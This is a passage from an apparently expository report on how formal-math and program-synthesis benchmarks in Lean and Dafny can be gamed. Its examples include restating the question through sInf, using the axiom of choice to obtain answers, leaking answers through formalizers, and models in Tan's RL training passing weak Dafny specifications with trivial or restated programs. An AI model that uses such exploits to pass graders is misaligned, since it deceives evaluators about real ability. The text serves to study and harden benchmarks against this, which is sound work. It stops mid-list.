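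None of this stops a solver from writing `sInf {n : ℕ | P n}` in a slot of type ℕ. The expression has the right type and refers to none of the theorem's variables. *Formal Conjectures* notes that the type checker can confirm that the proof is sound but "cannot judge whether the answer itself is mathematically meaningful". The paper leaves that judgement to mathematicians or to AI systems capable of mathematical reasoning. This is workable for a collection of research problems, since any result on an open conjecture gets a manual inspection anyway. It is harder for a benchmark that has to grade thousands of attempts, so a setter would want to restrict the type or vocabulary of the answer instead.

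### The two PutnamBench tracks

*PutnamBench* also keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so the same problem supports two tasks. In the "with answer" track, the correct answer is filled in and the solver only has to prove the theorem. In the "no answer" track, the solver must supply both the answer and the proof.

A problem from 1990 shows how much the difference can matter. A sequence starts with T₀ = 2, T₁ = 3 and T₂ = 6, and continues by the rule

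Tₙ = (n + 4)Tₙ₋₁ − 4nTₙ₋₂ + (4n − 8)Tₙ₋₃

The problem asks for a formula Tₙ = Aₙ + Bₙ in which A and B are well-known sequences. The answer is n! + 2ⁿ. The proof is a routine induction that checks the three starting values and uses algebra to show that the formula obeys the rule. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of factorials and powers of 2.

The slot for this problem holds a pair of functions from natural numbers to integers, and that type cannot express "well-known". A solver could define A by the rule above, with the same starting values, and let B be 0 everywhere. An easy induction then shows that T = A + B. This cannot happen in the "with answer" track, because the solver does not control the slot.

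According to the benchmark's developers, roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Sun and colleagues identified 346 such problems among the 672 Lean statements, about half. Yet AI developers have mostly avoided the harder task, in which the system must find the answer itself. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues counted 33 entries in the Lean leaderboard's "with answer" track and only 2 in its "no answer" track.

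A "with answer" score on PutnamBench measures the ability to prove a given statement. In July 2024, Tsoukalas reported that all the methods tested, with the correct answers filled in, had together proved 1 of 640 Lean problems. By March 2025, the leading entry had proved 8 of 657. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) proved all 672, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. The company's announcement doesn't specify a track, so it is unclear whether Aleph found the answers itself or was given them.

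A "no answer" score combines the ability to find an answer with the ability to prove it, so a low score can hide a strong result on one of them. Sun and colleagues' system uses GPT-5.4 to find answers and a smaller specialised model to prove them. It solved only 17 of the 346 problems completely, but when Sun and colleagues checked only the answers, 303 (88%) were correct. Most of the failures were therefore failures to prove correct answers. The score also depends on how graders treat restated answers. Sun and colleagues count a solution only if the answer stays within a permitted vocabulary, whereas a grader that ran Lean alone would give full credit for the infimum in the 2023 problem.

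### Formalizers that guess the answer

The program that writes the Lean statement can also defeat the purpose of the question by guessing an answer and writing it into the theorem, so that the solver doesn't have to find one. Hirtz and colleagues call this answer leakage.

The test used 300 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, nearly all of them questions rather than statements to prove. Each system received each problem without a solution and had to write a Lean statement for it. A language model then flagged every statement that contained a specific answer, whether or not the answer was correct. All the systems except Goedel-Formalizer-V2 used the same underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B.

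| System | Statements with a leaked answer |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 72.6% |
| Single pass, then a repair loop | 70.9% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for this task | 56.2% |
| Sage's four stages, without a repair loop | 1.0% |
| Sage, with a repair loop | 2.7% |

The repair loop sends a draft back for correction when Lean reports an error or when a language model finds a mismatch with the original problem. It barely reduced leakage, because the reviewing model accepts both guessed answers and existence claims and does not check whether a guess is right. Most of the reduction came from dividing the work into stages. Sage's first stage is not allowed to calculate an answer and has to rewrite the question as a claim that one exists. Leakage was already down to 1.0% before Sage had a repair loop.

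Many of the guesses were wrong. A separate language model judged whether each statement matched its problem, and Hirtz and colleagues sorted its reasons for rejecting statements. Of the 147 single-pass drafts that the judge rejected, it considered 84.4% mathematically false, or roughly 41% of all 300 problems. With the repair loop, it considered 80.6% of 129 rejected drafts false, or roughly 35% of all problems. For Sage, it was 18.1% of 138, or about 8% of all problems. These verdicts come from language models, and the judge may have mistaken some true statements for false ones, but the gap between Sage and the other two is too large for occasional errors to explain.

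A false theorem wastes a prover's time, and in a benchmark it looks like a problem that the prover failed to solve. A wrong guess can also produce a true theorem. In an example from Hirtz and colleagues, a model turns "find the minimum value of f(x)" into "f(x) ≥ 42 for every x", which drops the requirement that f reaches 42. If f(x) = x² + 1 and the model guesses 0, the theorem is x² + 1 ≥ 0, which is true and easy to prove, although the minimum is 1.

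The usual way of scoring formalizers can favour guessing. Hirtz and colleagues used an existing set of instructions for the judge, with an example in which a statement is approved because it contains the answer. In another example, a statement is rejected because the solver only has to check a given equation instead of deriving it. Under these instructions, 55.3% of the statements from the single-pass system with a repair loop both compiled and passed the judge, compared with 50.3% of Sage's. In 76.8% of the cases where the judge rejected one of Sage's statements, its reason was that the statement asserted that an answer existed without specifying it.

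## Restricting the form of a mathematical answer

Lean accepts `sInf S` as an answer of type ℕ just as it accepts 245, so a setter who leaves the answer open must also check what the solver writes. The setter can list the terms an answer may use, change the answer's type, allow only numerals, or compare the answer with a known one. These restrictions get stricter roughly in that order, and all of them reject some good answers along with the degenerate ones.

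### Permitted vocabularies

Sun and colleagues give each problem a permitted vocabulary A, and call an answer Ψ admissible if

UsedConstants(Ψ) ⊆ A

This means every constant in the answer must be on the list. In Lean, a constant is anything with a global name, such as the number π, the sine function or the relation "less than".

The check examines Lean's translation of the solver's text into a small core language, in which nearly every symbol becomes a named constant. The fraction 5/2, for example, becomes the division function `HDiv.hDiv` applied to two numerals, and each numeral uses the constant `OfNat.ofNat`. Set-builder notation introduces `setOf`, and "there exists" introduces `Exists`. Lean users can define their own notation, so a search of the typed text for "sInf" could miss the same function under another symbol.

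The checker then goes through the translated expression piece by piece and collects its constants. For a function applied to arguments, the checker collects constants from the function and from the arguments that a user would normally write. It skips what Lean adds, such as the names of types and the records that tell Lean how to add two numbers of a given type. If the answer is a function, such as the one that takes n to n!, the checker looks inside the function's body. "For all" is part of the core language's grammar and has no constant of its own, so the checker has a separate switch that rejects any answer containing it.

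Listing what is allowed works better here than listing what is forbidden. A solver might define a new constant `a` as `sInf S` and then answer `a`. The checker rejects this answer because `a` is not on the allowed list.

If the question is an existence claim, the checker must first find the answer inside the proof. It simplifies the compiled proof until the outermost step is visible. If that step supplies a witness, the witness is the answer. A proof that begins by splitting into cases, such as whether √2 raised to the power √2 is rational or irrational, does not simplify to this form, so the checker finds no answer in it.

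Sun and colleagues chose the lists by rule of thumb, based on where each problem came from. Besides PutnamBench, they used 75 problems from MathArena, a collection of recent contest questions. Of these, 30 are from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 33 from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and 12 from a harder set called Apex.

| Source | Constants allowed in a numerical answer |
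|---|---|
| AIME | Numerals |
| HMMT and Apex | Numerals, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, π and the exponential function |
| PutnamBench | All of these, plus factorials, binomial coefficients, remainders, rounding, logarithms, trigonometric functions and others |

A script adds constants if the answer is a pair, a set or a function. For the 1990 Putnam problem about the sequence T, whose answer is n! + 2ⁿ, the list of constants includes factorials, powers, comparisons and "if … then … else". Nothing on the list can define a sequence by recursion, so a solver cannot submit the rule from the question as one of the two "well-known" sequences the problem asks for.

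Sun and colleagues tested the lists by checking whether each one covered the constants in the problem's reference answer, the correct answer that the grader holds. The lists covered all 75 MathArena answers but only 301 of the 346 PutnamBench answers (87%). For the other 45 problems, the rules of thumb would have rejected the correct answer, so the researchers extended those lists by hand. Of these 45 answers, 25 needed quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), 20 needed set-builder notation, 5 needed rare constants and 3 needed sums or products, with some answers in more than one group.

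This test allows for only one way of writing each answer. For example, Mathlib has a named constant for the golden ratio, and an answer that used it instead of (1 + √5)/2 would fail the check. This matters little in Sun and colleagues' system, which returns a rejected answer to the model for another try, but it matters more for a solver with only one attempt.

### Accepted proofs with inadmissible answers

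Sun and colleagues also counted how many proofs Lean accepted with answers outside the vocabulary. They compared their system with GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an open model trained to write Lean proofs. These two models had to find the answer and write the proof together. A problem counts as solved if any of a fixed number of independent attempts succeeds.

| System | Problems | Attempts per problem | Solved with an admissible answer | Accepted by Lean only | Inadmissible share |
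|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | PutnamBench (346) | 4 | 8 | 134 | 94% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | PutnamBench (346) | 32 | 7 | 99 | 93% |
| Sun and colleagues' system | PutnamBench (346) | 32 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | MathArena (75) | 32 | 13 | 19 | 59% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | MathArena (75) | 32 | 7 | 18 | 72% |
| Sun and colleagues' system | MathArena (75) | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

A grader that relied on Lean alone would credit GPT-5.4 with 142 of the 346 PutnamBench problems, or 41%. Adding the vocabulary check lowers its score to 2.3%. Lean alone would also rank GPT-5.4 first, Goedel-Prover second with 106 problems and Sun and colleagues' system last with 17, although that system found and proved more admissible answers than the other two combined.

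GPT-5.4 had only four attempts at each PutnamBench problem because 32 would have cost about $1,430, so its counts there are not directly comparable with the others. Sun and colleagues' system has zeros because it checks the answer's vocabulary before trying to prove anything. Its models may still propose restated answers.

The 94% is best read as an upper limit on the share of degenerate answers. An AIME answer of 5 × 49 is inadmissible because the list allows only a numeral, but it hardly restates the triangle problem. Sun and colleagues inspected the answers that passed the check and found no circular ones. The same inspection of the 134 that failed would be useful.

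The counts also aren't evidence that the models cheated deliberately. The Lean statement doesn't list the permitted vocabulary, so a model given only the statement can't determine that `sInf` isn't allowed.

### What a list of constants misses

The answer {x | x² = 4} uses only set-builder notation, equality, a power and numerals, so it is permitted under any vocabulary that includes all four. For this question, the setter can leave set-builder notation out of the vocabulary, since {2, −2} needs only braces, numerals and a minus sign. But the same restriction would rule out the correct answers to the 20 Putnam problems that need the notation.

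When set-builder notation is allowed, the list of permitted terms helps only if the question involves something not on the list. One part of a 1965 Putnam problem asks for which real x a certain sequence converges, and the correct answer is {x | x ≥ 0}. An answer that restated the question would have to mention limits, which are not on the list, so the check would reject it.

It cannot work for "for which integers n is n² even?" Two possible answers are:

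- {n | there is an integer k with n = 2 × k}
- {n | there is an integer k with n × n = 2 × k}

The top line is a standard definition of the even numbers and a good answer, while the other restates the question. Both use the same constants: set-builder notation, "there exists", equality, multiplication and numerals. Since the check depends only on which constants occur, every vocabulary either admits both answers or rejects both.

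The collection rule itself also seems to have a gap. As Sun and colleagues state it, the rule covers only a function's explicit arguments. In Lean's core language, a numeral also has an implicit argument that gives its value in the type at hand, which Lean normally fills in but a user can supply by hand. The expression `@OfNat.ofNat ℕ 0 ⟨sInf S⟩` has type ℕ and equals `sInf S`, yet the rule would collect only the constant for numerals. Sun and colleagues don't report any model doing this, and a checker could prevent it by requiring the library's own value for every numeral.

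A list can also make a question unanswerable. The equation x + eˣ = 0 has the real root −W(1), where W is the Lambert function. The PutnamBench list includes exponentials and logarithms but not W. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, no combination of the listed functions equals this root, so a setter who used that list would reject every correct answer. The setter could catch this mistake by checking the list against a reference answer, but an open problem has none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling relies partly on implicit information about the answer's format.

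### Lists instead of sets, data instead of propositions

Hirtz and colleagues propose building the restriction into the answer's type, so that Lean enforces it without a separate checker. For "determine all real x with x² − 4 = 0", they ask for a list instead of a set:

```lean
def roots_query :
    { roots : List ℝ //
      roots.Nodup ∧ ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ roots ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 } := by
  refine ⟨[2, -2], ?_⟩
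  sorry
```

Each element of the type in braces pairs a list of real numbers with a proof that the list has no repeats and contains exactly the solutions. In the code, the solver has supplied the list [2, −2] and still has to replace "sorry" with the proof. The solver cannot give the set {x | x² − 4 = 0} as the answer, because it is not a list.

The target is also a definition instead of a theorem, so Lean keeps the answer as data. Lean normally prevents a proof that something exists from being used to produce the thing itself. Hirtz and colleagues use the same idea for yes/no questions, where the solver must return a proof of P or a proof of "not P", labelled to show which. For a multiple-choice question, the solver returns one of the letters with a proof of the corresponding statement.

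These types block the shortest exploits, but the axiom of choice gets around them. For the equation above, a solver can prove that the set of solutions is finite and then use choice to obtain a list of its members:

```lean
noncomputable def roots_by_choice
    (hS : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}.Finite) :
    { roots : List ℝ //
      roots.Nodup ∧ ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ roots ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 } :=
  ⟨hS.toFinset.toList, hS.toFinset.nodup_toList, fun x => by simp⟩
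```

Here `hS` is the proof of finiteness, which the solver must still provide. This is easy for a polynomial equation because Mathlib already contains a proof that a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. The result has type `List ℝ`, but nobody has worked out its elements. The same method would give a list of the real roots of any polynomial of degree 50.

The list type forces the solver to prove finiteness, which is sometimes a major result. Faltings proved in 1983 that a large class of curves have only finitely many points with rational coordinates, but the theorem does not provide a way to find them all. A solver who used it to produce a list would have done serious work but would not have identified any of the points.

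The yes/no version has a shorter exploit:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def decide_anything (P : Prop) : PSum P (¬P) :=
  if h : P then .inl h else .inr h
```

`PSum P (¬P)` is the type whose elements are labelled proofs of P or of "not P". The axiom of choice gives an element of this type for every proposition P, including any open conjecture, without revealing whether that element proves P or "not P". Hirtz and colleagues nevertheless describe the type as safe from the law of excluded middle.

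Both exploits need the keyword `noncomputable`, which Lean requires when a definition produces data but cannot be compiled into a running program. Hirtz and colleagues warn that classical logic can fill the slot in a related encoding, and they say the grader should forbid non-computable definitions. Their multiple-choice template also forbids them.

The ban closes both exploits, but it also excludes ordinary answers. Mathlib's square root and its constant π are non-computable, so a solver could no longer answer "determine all real x with x² = 2" with [√2, −√2]. Lists also have no room for infinite solution sets, as Hirtz and colleagues note. A 1962 problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all real x with

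√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2

The answer is the interval [−1, 1 − √127/32), which has infinitely many elements, so no finite list can contain them all. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a Lean version of this problem with a slot for a set and marks the slot `noncomputable`.

The ban also misses some degenerate answers, because a definition can be computable without anyone having run it. Mathlib's function `Nat.find` tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a number with a given property. In the Ramsey question about five acquaintances or five strangers, a program can test each group size n by going through every possible pattern of acquaintance. Once the solver has proved that some n works, `Nat.find` gives a computable definition of the smallest one. Lean would accept this definition, although the search is far too long for any computer to finish.

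Yes/no questions have the same weakness if the setter asks for a decision procedure. Mathlib includes a general test for whether a number is prime. A solver asked to decide whether a billion-digit number is prime can submit that test without running it, and Lean will accept it as the procedure.

Changing the type therefore doesn't remove the need to check how the solver wrote the answer. If the setter also requires the list to use only arithmetic and square roots, [√2, −√2] passes and the list obtained by choice does not. But a vocabulary without set-builder notation would do the same for an ordinary set. For yes/no questions, Carneiro's rule that the slot must contain the word True or False is simpler than any of these types, and Sun and colleagues' checker has a two-word vocabulary for such slots. The main advantage of the types is that they record in the Lean statement itself what kind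 of answer the setter wants.

### Numerals only

A stricter rule is to accept only numbers written out in digits. Lin and colleagues use this rule in a system that considers several candidate answers at once. One model suggests the candidates, another turns the problem into a Lean statement with a blank for the answer, and a prover searches for a proof that works for at least one candidate.

The right answer may be missing from the candidates. On a third of the problems, the smallest model that Lin and colleagues used for suggestions gave no correct answer in eight responses. They therefore let the prover propose new values, but it could then copy the question into the blank. To prevent this, they allow new values only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, and require the new values to have the same form. A string of digits cannot restate a condition, so the rule blocks restated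 answers without needing a reference answer.

Lin and colleagues measured how much this freedom helps the prover, using their smaller prover and candidate lists they controlled. When no list contained the correct answer, allowing new values raised the share of statements for which Lean accepted some value from 6.6% to 22.3%. When every list contained the correct answer, the share rose only from 33.9% to 35.7%.

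The 6.6% shows a limit of the rule. Every candidate in that test was wrong and the prover could not propose others, so Lean must have accepted wrong answers, presumably because the statements were unfaithful. The mistranslated problem about 12 candies required only that the answer divide 12, so it accepts the numeral 1. Restricting the form of an answer does not exclude such vacuous answers.

The same number can also be written in digits in more than one way. Lin and colleagues gave their prover a higher reward during training if two different values passed, so they had to make sure that 2 and 2.00 did not count as two answers.

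The rule's drawback is that it excludes most kinds of mathematical answer. It excludes 1/3, which is not a finite decimal, as well as √2, intervals and functions. When any candidate answer is of an excluded kind, Lin and colleagues' prover may only choose from the candidates.

Contest setters often avoid the problem by changing the question. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so if the natural answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, the setters ask for m + n. A setter could likewise ask for the sum of the squares of the solutions to x² = 4, which is 8. The drawback is that a solver can calculate such a sum from the polynomial's coefficients without finding any of its roots.

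For an open problem, the setter can use the rule if they already know that the answer is a whole number of manageable size. This is true of the question about five acquaintances or five strangers, but usually not of questions like "For which n does this equation have a solution?"

### Fixing the answer before the proof

Some systems separate finding an answer from proving it, so the prover never supplies the answer itself. One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO in Lean. According to Sun and colleagues, it used general language models to suggest hundreds of candidate answers, then wrote each candidate into the Lean statement and attempted a proof.

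*Discover and Prove* describes an open version of this approach. GPT-OSS-120B, a general model from OpenAI, solves the problem in ordinary mathematical language, checks its own reasoning for errors and revises it. The model then writes its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B receives only the completed statement.

Liu, Yin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, the prover received the original statement and had to fill both the slot and the proof. In the other, a language model had to find the answer and rewrite the statement in a single step. Both alternatives often led to proofs that copied conditions from the problem, and the researchers excluded these by hand. After the exclusions, the totals, which include problems that never needed an answer, were as follows:

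| Benchmark | Prover fills the slot | Answer and rewriting in one step | Answer first, then rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (660) | 23 | 19 | 36 |
| MiniF2F-Hard (244), mostly school-level contest problems | 57 | 38 | 201 |

The separation therefore does more than block exploits. Liu, Yin and colleagues suggest that the provers perform poorly on statements with an open slot because they have trained only on complete ones.

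GPT-OSS-120B could still write an answer that only restates the problem into the statement, since no vocabulary check follows. The results suggest that this was uncommon. On PutnamBench, *Discover and Prove* reports proofs for 19 of the 340 problems that ask for an answer. Even if all 19 answers were restatements, that would be far fewer than the 99 inadmissible answers Sun and colleagues found when the same prover, with the same number of attempts, chose its own answers. A model that solves a problem in ordinary language is probably less likely to answer with "the least element of S".

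This approach depends on the first model getting the answer right. GPT-OSS-120B found the correct answer to 86% of the PutnamBench problems and 61% of a harder set based on problems shortlisted for the IMO. To recover from wrong answers, Sun and colleagues' system also tries to disprove the completed statement, and looks for a new answer if it succeeds. This corrected only one answer on MathArena and none on PutnamBench.

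### Comparison with a reference answer

If the setter already knows the answer, the grader can compare the submitted answer with it. A test that only checks whether Lean can prove the two equal would still accept an answer that restates the problem, because a correct restatement is equal to the reference answer.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on formal problem-solving by limiting how an answer can be proved equal to the reference. Their test, restricted propositional equivalence, accepts an answer only if one of a few automatic tactics can prove the equality. The tactics include `rfl`, which checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, and `ring_nf`, which rearranges algebraic expressions. Two others search for a proof by rewriting with known facts or applying standard rules. The idea is that a person chose the reference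 answer, so an answer that is easy to convert into it is probably one that a person would accept.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 300 answers that people had already marked right or wrong. It accepted none of the wrong answers and about 97% of the right ones. This is good evidence that the method recognises different ways of writing a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about how the method handles restated answers, because the models that produced the sample answered in ordinary language and had no Lean checker to exploit.

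The test accepts a restated answer whenever the tactics can solve the problem on their own. For example, the reference answer to "What is the remainder when 2²⁰ is divided by 7?" is 4. A solver can return `2 ^ 20 % 7`, and `norm_num` will prove that it equals 4. For a harder problem, the tactics usually fail and the grader rejects the restatement. The set of accepted restatements therefore depends on how strong the tactics are, and it will change if Lean's developers improve them.

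The results on Liu and colleagues' 324-problem version of PutnamBench resemble Sun and colleagues' findings. Lean accepted answers and proofs from one older prover, LeanSTaR, for 41% of the problems, but none of the answers matched the reference. Another older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, matched the reference on one problem and had unmatched answers accepted on 22%. Some of the unmatched answers may have been good ones that the tactics could not convert, but this is unlikely to explain most of them, because neither prover could prove more than 1.54% of the problems when given the correct answers.

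Liu and colleagues also tried requiring the solver to work forwards from the conditions to the answer, as a person would when solving an equation. The share of problems for which Lean accepted an unmatched answer fell from between 9% and 41% to about 1% or less on all three of their benchmarks. The PutnamBench result is weak evidence, because Lean accepted only one answer there, and it did not match. The format does not guarantee a low share, because a solver could still return the original condition unchanged. The comparison also involved different models, and the forward version used DeepSeek-V3, a general model, with ten worked examples to imitate. It solved fewer problems, at best 15.5% of a set of school-level problems, against 23.8% for the best prover without the requirement.

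*CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 counting and arrangement problems, 45 of which ask for an answer. The solver submits an answer and a proof. If the answer is not identical to the reference, the grader first tries to prove the two equal with `rfl` and `norm_num`. If these fail, the solver sees the reference answer and may write its own proof that they are equal.

That last step could let a solver submit a restated answer and learn the real one from the grader before doing the mathematics. *CombiBench* therefore limits the proof of equality to 42 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. This rules out a long argument but not a long calculation, which a short command can start. For example, one problem asks how many arrangements of the numbers 1 to 8 leave no even number in its natural position. The answer is 24,024. A solver could submit "the number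 of arrangements with this property" and then prove the equality with the 13-character command `native_decide`, which tells Lean to compile and run the count over only 40,320 arrangements.

The second stage made no difference in practice. A simpler comparison using only exact matches and `rfl` gave identical results, which Liu, Lin and colleagues take to mean that the models' answers were either completely right or completely wrong. But the best model solved only 7 of the 100 problems, so there were few chances for the two methods to give different results.

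Comparing an answer with a reference also catches errors that restrictions on form miss. In the candy problem, the reference is 3, so a grader would reject the vacuous answer 1 even though the faulty Lean statement accepts it. But the comparison works only if the question has one correct answer or asks for the complete set. If a question asks for any day when three colleagues are free and the reference is the 14th, a grader that tests for equality will reject the 20th, even if all three are free then too. The comparison is also impossible for open problems, which have no reference answer.

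### Choosing a restriction

The restrictions can be combined, and a setter may need several of them for a benchmark with different kinds of answer.

| Restriction | Degenerate answers it blocks | Good answers it rejects | Works on open problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted vocabulary | Restatements that need an unlisted constant, such as `sInf` | Answers in unlisted terms, such as W(1) | Yes, if the setter can predict the terms the answer needs |
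| Lists and data types | Sets that copy the condition, and direct use of excluded middle; choice gets around both | Infinite sets | Yes, for finite solution sets and yes/no questions |
| The same types with a ban on non-computable definitions | Also answers obtained by choice, but not searches that nobody has run | Also answers containing √2 or π | Yes, within the same limits |
| Integers and finite decimals only | All restated answers, but not vacuous numerals such as 1 | 1/3, √2, sets and functions | Yes, if the setter knows the answer is such a number |
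| Answer fixed before the proof | Restatements by the prover, but not by the model that supplies the answer | None because of their form | Yes |
| Comparison with a reference answer, using limited tactics | Restatements that the tactics cannot evaluate, and vacuous answers that differ from the reference | Forms that the tactics cannot match, and other valid answers where several exist | No |

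## Specifying a program so that a trivial one does not pass

The integer square root of n is the largest whole number whose square is at most n, so the integer square root of 10 is 3. A solver asked to write a program that computes it can submit the line `return isqrt(n)` if the language has a function of that name. The program is correct for every n, and an engineer who needs integer square roots should probably write this. But it only calls a function that already does the task, so a setter can't tell from it whether the solver can devise the algorithm.

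The one-line program passes whether the setter asks for a proof that it is correct on every input or runs it on some inputs and checks the results.

### Allowing only some symbols in the program

Research on generating programs from specifications has long restricted what the finished program may contain. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, specify the integer square root of a whole number n ≥ 0 like this:

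find z such that z is an integer and z² ≤ n < (z + 1)²

A specification describes the result without giving a way to compute it. Manna and Waldinger let specifications include constructs that no computer can run directly, such as "for all", "for some" and "find z such that", because these are close to how people think.

Their method extracts the program from a proof that a suitable z exists for every n. The proof is a table in which each row contains an assertion or a goal, and usually an output expression, which is the piece of program built so far. The first goal is the condition on z, and its output is z. Each deduction rule adds a row with a new assertion or goal. When a rule replaces z with something more specific, it makes the same replacement in the output. The derivation is complete when a row has the goal "true" and an output containing only primitives, the basic operations of the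 target language.

The system cannot return the specification, "the z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)²", as the program, because it is not a primitive. Whether `isqrt` is a primitive depends on the language. Python's standard library includes it, so anyone who sets the task in Python has to exclude it by name.

Restricting the output to primitives does not help when the conditions are weak. To illustrate one of their rules, Manna and Waldinger take the goal of finding a z that both a and b divide, with z + 1 as the output. Every nonzero integer divides 0, so the rule sets z to 0 and the output becomes 0 + 1. This illustrates the rule well, but 0 is a vacuous answer for anyone who wanted a useful common multiple of a and b. The restriction would not exclude it, because 0 + 1 contains only primitives.

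Later systems let the user decide which symbols the program may contain. In *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (2024), a specification has the form

∀x ∃y F(x, y)

which means that every input x has an output y that meets the condition F. The user also lists the computable symbols. A theorem prover then searches for an expression r(x), built only from those symbols, for which F(x, r(x)) always holds. F may contain other symbols, so `isqrt` can appear in the specification and still be unavailable to the program.

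*Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) applies the ban to symbols the user has marked as uncomputable and to Skolem functions, which are names the prover introduces for objects known to exist. Otherwise the prover could show that an output exists, name it, and return the name as the program, which would be another form of the axiom-of-choice exploit. *Synthesiz3 This* (Hozzová and Bjørner, 2025) enforces the same separation for functions without recursion, using Z3, an automatic solver for logical constraints.

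### Adding a grammar

A list of symbols controls which operations a program uses but not how it combines them. In syntax-guided synthesis, the setter controls both. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) describes such a task as a logical condition φ on an unknown function f and a grammar that generates the allowed programs. The solver must find an expression generated by the grammar that makes φ true for every input when it replaces f.

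*What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (2015) points out that a specification can itself be a simple, unoptimised program. A solver could then return the specification word for word, and only the grammar would rule this out.

The integer square root of a small number makes a convenient example. Suppose φ requires that, for every whole number n from 0 to 15,

f(n)² ≤ n < (f(n) + 1)²

If `isqrt` is available and there is no grammar, f(n) = isqrt(n) is an acceptable answer. Now suppose the setter adds this grammar:

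```text
E → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | if n < K then E else E
K → 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 15
```

Here E stands for a program, K for a constant to compare with n, and the vertical bars separate the alternatives. No rule produces `isqrt`, so the solver has to find the points at which the square root changes. One correct program is:

```text
if n < 1 then 0 else if n < 4 then 1 else if n < 9 then 2 else 3
```

The grammar also generates a program that tests n < 1, n < 2 and so on up to n < 15, and returns a separate answer for each n. This tabulated answer satisfies φ. To exclude it, the setter can limit the program to three comparisons, the fewest that can separate four possible outputs. The grammar can express that limit with separate rules for programs with one, two and three comparisons.

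A grammar can also exclude every correct program. If φ covered all whole numbers instead of stopping at 15, this grammar would contain no solution, because its programs never return more than 3 and the integer square root of 16 is 4. The setter would have to add arithmetic and some form of loop or recursion.

### Weak and leaking specifications

For larger tasks, setters often write a formal specification and leave the form of the program open. Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), uses such specifications to supply the reward for training. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, `requires` introduces a condition on the inputs, and `ensures` introduces a condition on the result, called a postcondition. The verifier tries to prove that the result meets its postconditions for every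 permitted input.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 programming exercises and kept another 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a formal specification and an empty program body to fill in, usually with a description of the task in English and sometimes with helper functions. The model made eight attempts at each training task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not verify it, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the specification or switched off verification also earned 0. (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, use similar checks to catch unproved assumptions that a model has inserted into a proof.)

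The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps. Since a program that only compiles earns 0.1, Dafny must have verified between about 53% and 58% of the model's programs at that point.

Tan then inspected the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the training software had logged throughout the run. Many of the verified programs were very short. This is the answer to a task called Cowbell Packing, without the condition on valid inputs:

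```dafny
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a vacuous answer passes, such as a program that ignores its inputs and returns 0.

In a task about the area of a farm, the specification used a helper function that already computed the answer. Again without the conditions on valid inputs, the task and the model's solution were:

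```dafny
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

This specification is strong enough to determine the result for every input, but it contains the formula the solver was supposed to find, so the program only restates that formula.

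Tan's formal measure of cheating is the hack rate, the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden construct such as `assume false`. The two programs above do neither, so they count as strict successes.

It is hard to tell how common these flaws were, because five tasks are a small sample and Tan lists types of failure without counting them. To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 Dafny tasks from several sources for faithfulness to the original problem, leakage and difficulty. The filter kept 1,149 tasks (49%), including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the collection of exercises behind the first experiment. But it also removed tasks for being too easy, so these figures don't show how many specifications were defective.

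When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. In another experiment, a larger model was given the verifier's error messages and up to four attempts at each task. Dafny verified a program for 31.1% of the held-out tasks at the end of training, up from 5.4% before it. This result is more credible than the earlier 0.581, though the filter relies on a language model's judgements and was designed to let some leakage through.

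For the farm task, a setter could mark the helper as `ghost`. Dafny's specifications and proofs can use a ghost function, but compiled code cannot call it, so the keyword has the same effect as marking a symbol uncomputable. The solver could still copy the formula from the function's body. To prevent this, the setter could instead define the result as the number of unit squares left in an a-by-b grid after removing one row and one column. That number is (a − 1)(b − 1), which equals the formula, so the specification would be just as complete, but the solver would have to work out the formula or count the squares.

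### Several true properties can still be too few

A longer list of conditions isn't necessarily a strong one. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, give an example from FVAPPS, another benchmark of programming tasks in Lean. A candidate wants the votes of n people. Voter i will accept a payment of pᵢ coins, or will vote for free once mᵢ others have joined. The task is to calculate the smallest total payment that wins every vote. The specification has four parts:

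- The answer is at least 0.
- The answer is at most the sum of all the prices.
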